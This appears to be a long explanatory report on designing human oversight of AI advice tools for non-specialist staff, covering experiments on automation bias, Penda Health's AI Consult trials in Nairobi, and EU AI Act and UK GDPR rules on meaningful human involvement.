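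Prompts could also become more useful over time if they teach people something. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and others, in which students learned more from demanding lessons than from easy, passive ones, though they thought the opposite. If a prompt sends the adviser to the claimants' guide once, he may remember the 30-day rule and not need the prompt for the next client with extra shifts. A question that makes him look something up seems more likely to have this effect than a delay.

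A charity could test which of these happens by showing staff a few known wrong suggestions in practice cases, with and without the prompt, in the first week and again in the twelfth. If the prompt makes a difference only in the first week, the charity should remove it. Microsoft's guidance warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. Asking staff whether they find the prompts helpful is a poor substitute for this test, since participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gave the highest ratings to a combination that did not clearly work.

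### The cost in a busy service

Suppose a charity has 50 advisers who each ask the chatbot 20 questions a day, and each question triggers a reflection prompt that takes 30 seconds. The prompts would use up 500 minutes a day, which is longer than a full-time adviser's working day. The charity would have to see fewer clients or hire someone.

Suppose also that the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and that advisers respond to the prompt as participants in the meal experiment seem to have done when they chose which ingredient to remove. Out of 1,000 answers a day, the prompt would lead advisers to correct 19 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 45 of the 900 right ones. Even ignoring the time advisers spend on it, the prompt would do more good than harm only if following a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

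The results are better if the charity uses the prompt only for the kinds of question the chatbot often gets wrong. If 100 of those questions are about changes in circumstances, and the chatbot is right on only 60 of them, the prompt would correct about eight answers, spoil three and take 50 minutes. These figures are invented, except for the rates from the meal experiment, which might be quite different for benefits advice. Still, the example shows why a prompt that is worthwhile for some questions can be harmful when used for every question.

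Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using the strongest forcing functions in only a small share of cases, which software would choose based on how unsure the AI is and how much the user enjoys thinking. Using the AI's uncertainty depends on its confidence being accurate, which is not a safe assumption. Using the user's enjoyment of thinking would require the charity to collect psychological profiles of its staff, who might well object. Choosing cases by topic is cruder but easier to explain, and a benefits specialist could draw up the list of topics in an afternoon.

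Whether a prompt is worth the time it takes also depends on what the adviser can do in that time. Thirty seconds of silence while a client waits is awkward and gains little, but if the adviser uses the time to ask her about rent, he is doing part of his job and may learn something that changes the advice.

### Better tools or more friction

Many people who run such services would say that staff need better tools rather than prompts that slow them down, and the case for this is strong. At the rates in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, improving a chatbot's accuracy from 85% to 95% would raise caseworkers' own accuracy by about 5.4 percentage points without taking any of their time. If the chatbot stayed at 85%, a prompt that completely undid the harm from wrong suggestions without putting anyone off a right one would raise caseworkers' accuracy by 2.9 points. That gain would disappear if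 the prompt lowered their accuracy after right suggestions by 3.4 points.

Extra steps can also drive people away. Use of Nava's chatbot declined during its pilot even though it had no compulsory questions. An adviser who has to answer one every time may switch to a general chatbot on his phone, which has no such questions and no vetted sources.

The charity often can't improve the tool, because it buys the chatbot from a company that decides when to update the model. But next week it can add a question about rent. Even a better model would make some errors, and the adviser would have less practice at catching them. These reasons justify a few prompts on questions where a mistake would be serious, but not a prompt on every answer.

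However accurate the chatbot becomes, it can't warn the adviser about help with rent if nobody has told it that the client gets any. In Vals AI's June comparison, letting models ask follow-up questions nearly doubled their average score. Like a reflection prompt, a follow-up question slows the adviser down and makes him think about the case, but it also improves the chatbot's answer.

Before answering a staff member's question about a client, the chatbot could ask him "Does she get help with rent?" and use his reply. He would have an obvious reason to take the question seriously, because a careless reply would get him a worse answer. But the chatbot, or whoever set it up, would still have to know that rent is relevant. If nobody has thought of the fact that matters for this client, he will answer every question correctly and still miss it.

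## Whether the tool or the person should judge first

In the invented case, the chatbot answers before the adviser has said what he thinks. A charity could reverse the order, so that he answers first and the chatbot checks him. It could also have the chatbot set out the evidence and leave the answer to him. The question about two months of extra shifts would then look like this:

| Design | What happens | What the adviser needs |
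|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends and the person reviews | The chatbot shows "No, temporary earnings do not count", and he accepts or rejects it. | Enough knowledge, or a good enough source, to recognise a wrong answer |
| The person decides and the tool checks | He types "Advised client that she need not report". The chatbot shows a warning if its own answer is different, and otherwise nothing. | A first answer |
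| The tool gives evidence and the person decides | The chatbot lists what counts for and against reporting, with no answer. | Time to read the evidence and the ability to weigh it |

### Anchoring

The usual reason for having the person judge first is to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point despite later evidence. An adviser who sees the chatbot's "no" first may read the claimants' guide looking for a reason to say no. If he works out his own answer first, the chatbot can't influence it.

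However, people can anchor on their own answers too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first. An adviser who has decided on "no" while a client waits may therefore stick to it when the chatbot correctly disagrees.

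### When the person has no first answer

An adviser who has never heard of the 30-day rule can't give a considered first answer. If the chatbot requires one, he will probably guess and then be inclined to defend his guess. It would be better to let him answer "I don't know" and then show him the relevant passage or the name of a specialist.

He may also be wrong without realising it. If he is sure that temporary work does not count, answering first reveals that belief, and a chatbot that has the rule right can warn him. But if the chatbot has made the same mistake, it will not warn him, and he may take the lack of a warning as a sign that he is right.

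Reviewing a recommendation is easiest for people who have no answer of their own, because they can simply accept it. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment with caseworkers showed that this also makes their review risky.

### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the third design "evaluative AI". He explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

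People may feel differently when they have work to finish. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

Miller bases his argument on how skilled people decide. They use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation can interrupt this by fixing their attention on one option. The adviser has no such intuition about benefits. He can manage when the only options are "report" and "don't report", but if a client asks what help she can get, he can't propose a benefit he has never heard of. Miller allows for this by letting the tool narrow the options. He also says the design suits infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. A busy advice session doesn't fit that description.

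Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with members of the public, who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their software calculated a "weight of evidence" for each fact about the house:

weight = log(probability of the fact if the answer is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of other houses. For an old house, the weight in favour of "low" is log(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. If 20% of low-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 50% of others, a fireplace has a weight of about −0.9. An old house with a fireplace scores about 0.2 in total, which is slight support for a low price. (These figures are invented, and adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent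 of each other.)

One group of participants saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three possible prices. The third group made the best decisions. They relied less on wrong predictions than the first group did, but underrelied slightly more on right ones. They also paid more attention to the evidence than to what they already knew, which would help an adviser who knows little, as long as the evidence is good.

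Le and colleagues chose house prices because the task requires no specialist knowledge, so the result may not apply to benefits advice. The evidence also differs, because many facts each make a high house price a little more or less likely, whereas a single sentence in the claimants' guide settles whether the client must report her earnings. A list of points for and against could mislead the adviser, since a chatbot that has to find something in favour of "don't report" might quote the rule about one-off gifts and make a clear case look balanced. For a question like this, it is better to quote only the sentence that settles it. Evaluative AI seems more useful for questions of judgment, such as whether a client should challenge a decision or accept it.

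### Delaying the advice in face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each experiment compared showing advice with the photographs to showing advice or extra information later, or only in some cases.

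In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the verdict was always on the screen.

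In the second study, 77 people always saw the tool's verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for the score on 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they followed the verdict less often, whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict. The score did not settle their doubts, and they were less accurate on those pairs.

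The third experiment is closest to having the chatbot check the adviser. Its 86 participants gave their own answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. They could then change their answer. As a share of all decisions, their errors were:

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
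| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Both designs beat having no AI.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This is true of how people responded to the advice they saw. When the AI correctly told them their first answer was wrong, they kept it 41% of the time. But they saw correct advice only when they had made a mistake, so they had fewer chances to reject it, and these rejections were a smaller share of all decisions.

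The third row of the table matters most for non-specialists. People who judged first followed fewer of the wrong AI verdicts they saw, but the AI could not warn them when they had made the same mistake as it had. Counting those cases, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% for people who saw the advice from the start.

This problem would be worse for the adviser, because the participants' first answers were right about 88% of the time. Suppose he guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right, while the chatbot gets 90 right. Half of the chatbot's ten mistakes would match his guesses, so no disagreement would alert him to them. If he switched answers on the remaining disagreements as often as the participants did (59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong), he would finish with about 76 right answers, compared with 90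 if he had copied the chatbot. He would probably switch more often than they did, since he would know he was guessing, but then guessing first would have helped him little.

### Recommendations in medical emergencies

Mastrianni and colleagues tested two of the designs on experts with very little time. They recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems, all trained in treating serious injuries. Each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recording described each case for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish.

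In some cases they had no AI. In others, a screen summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted anything abnormal. In the rest, the screen also ended with a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
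| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that decisions were more likely to be correct. Only the version with a recommendation clearly beat having no AI, and it didn't slow the clinicians down. But the last row shows that the difference between the two versions could be chance, so these results don't establish that a recommendation works better than evidence alone. Miller proposes setting out evidence for and against each treatment, which the summary didn't do.

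It is unclear how much the recommendations themselves helped. Clinicians finished about a third of the cases before the recommendation appeared. In 66 cases, they saw a correct recommendation after giving a wrong answer, and they changed only 15 of those answers. The answers they settled on before the recommendation appeared were also more accurate (64%) than answers in the version with the summary alone (55%), although the screens were identical up to that point. The 64% excludes answers that clinicians later changed, which may explain some of the gap, and chance may explain the rest.

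Because the recommendation came last, most clinicians already had an answer when they saw it. One said a recommendation they disagreed with was useful even when it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". Such a disagreement is more useful to a trauma surgeon than to the adviser, who might not know enough to tell whether the tool was right.

### AI Consult and its three alerts

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the second design every day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, less training than a doctor, and treat everything from fevers in babies to high blood pressure in adults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks an officer's notes during the visit.

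In the first version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs by itself whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to something else. It sends the notes to a language model, which returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider:

| Alert | What it means | What the officer sees | What the officer has to do |
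|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open it to read the advice |
| Red | A serious safety concern | A pop-up | Open and acknowledge it before continuing |

Penda reserved red alerts for likely or serious harm to avoid alert fatigue, and the officer can leave the decision unchanged even after one. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts at first, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

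Penda also had to decide when to run the check. It considered waiting until the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The adviser would have the same problem if his chatbot checked only the note he saves after the conversation.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI paid for the study and employed several of its co-authors.

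A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing whether the officer had used the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March, after a month for officers to get used to the tool, those who had it made fewer errors of every kind:

| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
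|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The doctors were evidently strict, since they found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. They could count either a wrong medicine or missing advice to the patient as an error.

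The ratings have two weaknesses. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so this is not a strong reason to doubt the result. The more serious weakness is that the doctors saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). An officer who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers could have looked careless, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more down. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than the care.

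Red alerts made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and ran the tool invisibly for a comparison group of officers. The share started at 35 to 40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. By then Penda had fixed technical faults that delayed or hid alerts, coached officers individually and shown them how they compared with colleagues. Requiring officers to acknowledge an alert was therefore probably not enough, although the early faults make this hard to judge.

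The doctors also found errors in 21% of diagnoses and 34% of treatments where the tool's last response was green. An adviser could easily read a green tick beside his note as proof that the note was right.

### The trial of patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, accepted by *Nature Medicine* in June 2026) reports a larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed results for 9,347.

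The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors judged each reported failure without knowing which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not (94 of 4,654). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

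### How the adjusted result can point the other way

The raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool, most likely because officers with and without the tool saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw rates partly reflect where the officers worked.

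In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool looks harmful in the last row only because most of the patients it was used for went to Clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis corrected for this by allowing for differences between clinics. It also allowed for differences between officers, so that one officer with many patients and many failures would not distort the result.

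The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Why better notes did not mean healthier patients

In a review of 2,000 visits, the trial's expert panel gave better ratings to the notes of officers with AI Consult. Their odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. There are several reasons why these improvements might not have affected treatment failure.

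Most patients at a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer writes. Because only 2% of cases failed, most of the improved notes must have belonged to patients who would have recovered anyway. Recovery also depends on things outside the clinic, such as whether a patient takes the medicine.

The notes may also have improved more than the care patients received. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

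Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some officers had good reason to be sceptical. One in the earlier study complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

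Finally, the two groups may have been more alike than planned. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers without the tool had probably used it shortly before and may have kept habits they learned from it. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had it.

### What the trial could not detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few changes to routine care halve failures, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. At about four US cents per patient, even a small benefit could be worthwhile.

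The trial provides even less evidence about rare, serious harm. The whole study had 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and the reviewers did not attribute any of them to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also too short to show whether treating someone's blood pressure prevented a stroke years later.

Both Penda studies compared the tool with no tool, so they can't show whether officers should judge first. Testing this would need a third group that saw the AI's recommendation before writing their own. Clinical officers are also better able than the adviser to judge first, because their training nearly always gives them a diagnosis for the tool to check.

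AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded. A newer model might miss fewer errors and send fewer mistaken alerts, and officers might then take the alerts more seriously. But most of the red alerts the panel reviewed were already sound, so a better model would do little for patients if officers still didn't act on its advice.

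## What the law counts as real human involvement

A clinical officer at Penda writes her own diagnosis before AI Consult comments on it, so she clearly takes part in the decision. An adviser who approves whatever an AI tool puts on his screen is a harder case, and it raises two legal questions. The EU's AI Act addresses whether the tool's maker built it so that people can oversee it. UK data protection law addresses whether a decision legally counts as automated even though a person was present.

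Neither law clearly covers the client's question about extra shifts, because the adviser only gives advice and the client decides what to report. So suppose the charity also runs a hardship fund for the local council. A tool scores each applicant and recommends a grant or a refusal, and an adviser must confirm the result before the applicant hears anything. A wrong refusal could leave a family without money for food.

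### Article 14 and the design of the tool

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expects to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Annex III lists high-risk uses, including tools that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. If the charity were in an EU country, its hardship-fund tool would probably be high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains benefit rules to its advisers probably would not. The Act's oversight rules are therefore likely not to cover many of the tools that non-specialist staff use.

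The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, including the amendments of July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that develops the tool, has to supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things:

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the hardship fund |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The adviser knows that the tool often misjudges people with irregular pay, and notices if it suddenly refuses twice as many applicants. |
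| Remain aware of automation bias | He knows that he may follow a recommendation without checking it enough. |
| Interpret the output correctly | He knows whether a score of 62 is a probability, a ranking or something else. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve a grant when the tool recommends a refusal. |
| Intervene or stop the system | He can halt it if it starts to refuse everyone. |

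An inspector can easily check whether the tool has a stop button or lets the adviser overrule it, but will find it much harder to check whether the adviser understands the tool or remains aware of their own bias. The stop button also matters less here than for a machine that runs by itself, because nothing happens to an applicant until the adviser confirms.

Article 14 does not name any of the three design rules. An explanation could help the adviser interpret the score, a confirmation step gives him a chance to override it, and a reflection prompt might keep him aware of automation bias. The provider can build these measures into the tool or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put them in place. Either way, they must suit the risk, how independently the system works and where people use it.

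All five points concern what overseers are able to do, and none sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. The article opens by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a regulator could reasonably demand evidence of that. But a provider could argue that it has complied once the adviser has a clear screen, a manual and a button for overruling the tool.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, national or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

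### Article 26 and the people who do the overseeing

Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the charity. According to the law firm DLA Piper's article *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Support could include enough time for each case, but the Act does not specify this.

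DLA Piper also describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist is more practical than the Act, though it is not aimed at charities or councils. It includes training with realistic scenarios, a log of decisions, a review after each failure and the authority to suspend the system. DLA Piper adds that disagreeing with a tool may require more justification than agreeing with it. This could discourage the adviser from overruling a refusal even though he has full authority to do so.

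None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The detailed guidance is also unfinished. Spain's AI supervision agency last revised its guide to Article 14 on 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guide isn't legally binding, and the agency planned to update it after the Omnibus. One of its measures for raising awareness is a "forced error", which seems similar to planting known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. The guide also suggests that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more checks and governance the system needs. A tool for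 advisers who know little about the subject would therefore need more testing before they see it.

One of AESIA's examples shows how easily guidance can assume that oversight works. A faulty device misreads a patient's blood, an AI system recommends the wrong insulin dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor checked. But a doctor who saw only the faulty reading might well have approved the dose. To catch the error, she would have needed a second reading or some other sign that the device had failed.

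Providers are also waiting for a European standard, prEN 18229-1, which is due to cover how to build oversight into a system, what deployers should do and what skills their overseers need. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the Act's matching requirements. The standard was still under development on 18 February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, a German engineering association.

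### Who has to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only one. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments and warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop was not a feasible safeguard in every case. The explanatory text of the final Act no longer contains that warning.

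Their main criticism is that the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen, but tiredness, workload, training and whether staff have to account for their decisions also contribute. The company that sells the hardship-fund tool can redesign the screen, but it can't stop the charity from giving an adviser sixty applications a day. Article 26 fills part of this gap by requiring competent and trained overseers, though it does not make deployers responsible for preventing automation bias as such.

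A provider might also try to meet the awareness requirement just by adding a notice, such as "You may rely on this tool too much". Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this, and argue that regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce automation bias. The autism study supports their argument, because a general warning would not have helped the clinicians see which suggestions to doubt.

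However, a provider that fears blame for overreliance could show so many warnings that staff rely on the tool too little, which would harm the charity and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as machines don't take over the decisions. That choice about who should hold power is defensible, but an adviser could still refuse a family a grant by mistake.

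Enforcement is difficult in either case. To prove that automation bias caused a bad decision, an investigator has to know what the right decision was, and many decisions have no agreed answer. The investigator would also need a long record of the adviser's decisions, ideally including some made without the tool, because one wrong approval is not enough to prove bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the results. This would be better than a notice on the screen, but the people writing the standards would still face hard choices, because features such as explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments and increased it in others.

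### When UK law treats a decision as automated

In the UK, the question is whether a person took a real part in the decision. The rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the previous rules generally banned such decisions, with a few narrow exceptions.

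The chapter on the *Rights of the data subject* divides the rules like this:

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. |
| 22B | Restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. |
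| 22C | Requires the organisation to tell people about these decisions and let them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. |
| 22D | Lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. |

Article 22A also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The hardship-fund tool profiles applicants when it scores them. An adviser may not know why an applicant scored 62 rather than 70, which makes it harder to disagree with the score.

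These rules give the charity a reason to claim that its advisers take part in decisions. If their involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply, and an applicant has no right under that article to contest a refusal. The incentive was stronger under the old law, when the same claim could make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful.

People who apply for emergency money often mention an illness or disability, which is sensitive data. If the tool uses that information and the adviser's involvement is only token, the charity needs the applicant's explicit consent or another narrow legal ground, such as a law that authorises the decision, provided there is also a substantial public interest. A charity that wrongly believes its advisers are meaningfully involved could therefore break the law without realising it.

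EU countries kept the older ban. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine over software that deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. The Dutch regulator found that the decisions were fully automated. The case shows how large a fine can depend on that classification, but it gives little guidance on decisions where a person only clicks "confirm".

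### The regulator's draft test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
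- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The charity therefore can't always confirm only the risky drafts and sample the rest. It could still sample routine case notes, which usually decide nothing, but if it checked only one refusal in ten, the other nine would be automated.

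Involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. In law enforcement, however, the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows an authority to leave out the safeguards for reasons such as national security, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

In the ICO's example of real involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. This is a fairly easy case because the manager can judge lateness without special knowledge and can ask the employee why he was late.

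The draft criteria are less helpful for non-specialist staff. They mention training on the system, but an adviser is more likely to miss an error because he doesn't know the subject than because he doesn't know the system. The last criterion may partly cover this, since he can't take a relevant factor into account if he doesn't know it is relevant. A separate ICO page, *Meaningful human involvement*, includes "competence" in its test, along with authority and discretion. The final guidance would be more useful if it said explicitly that competence includes knowing the rules behind the decision.

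The ICO's draft guidance does not seem to have been finalised by early November 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and the ICO's *List of guidance in development* schedules publication for winter 2026. The previous guidance is still available through the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described it as still forthcoming on 9 November. An organisation that buys a tool now can therefore consult the law itself, but only a draft of the regulator's current interpretation.

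### What the ICO found among employers

In recruitment, organisations may often overestimate how much humans are involved in their decisions. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO heard from more than 30 employers about how they used automation to choose between job applicants. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires.

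The employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. The finding can't show what share of all employers have the problem. Volunteers might be more confident than average that they comply, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but that is a guess. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), treats the report as a strong signal that the ICO may take enforcement action.

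The ICO also found that employers who involve people in decisions need to do so consistently for all candidates at the same stage. If a manager reads the top fifty applications while the software rejects the other four hundred, no human is involved in those rejections, however carefully she considers the fifty.

These findings cast doubt on figures in the regulator's impact assessment of the draft guidance. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites surveys in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. It suggests that the 1% is low because many systems keep some human involvement and organisations label them "decision support". But the recruitment report found that this label was often wrong, so the true figure could be well above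 1%. The 84% figure measures only whether someone looks at the output, not whether they could or would change it.

### Three advisers with the same tool

In this invented example, three of the charity's advisers use the same hardship-fund tool. Owen clicks "confirm" after about ten seconds, without reading the application. Priya reads the application and the tool's reasons carefully, but her manager doesn't let her depart from the recommendation. Marta has twenty minutes for each application, training in the tool and the fund's rules, and the authority to overrule the tool's recommendations.

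| The ICO's criteria | Owen | Priya | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision before it takes effect | In form only | Yes, but it can't change the result | Yes |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes, but does not try | No | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Understands the system | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Considers the relevant facts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely classification | Automated | Automated | Not automated |

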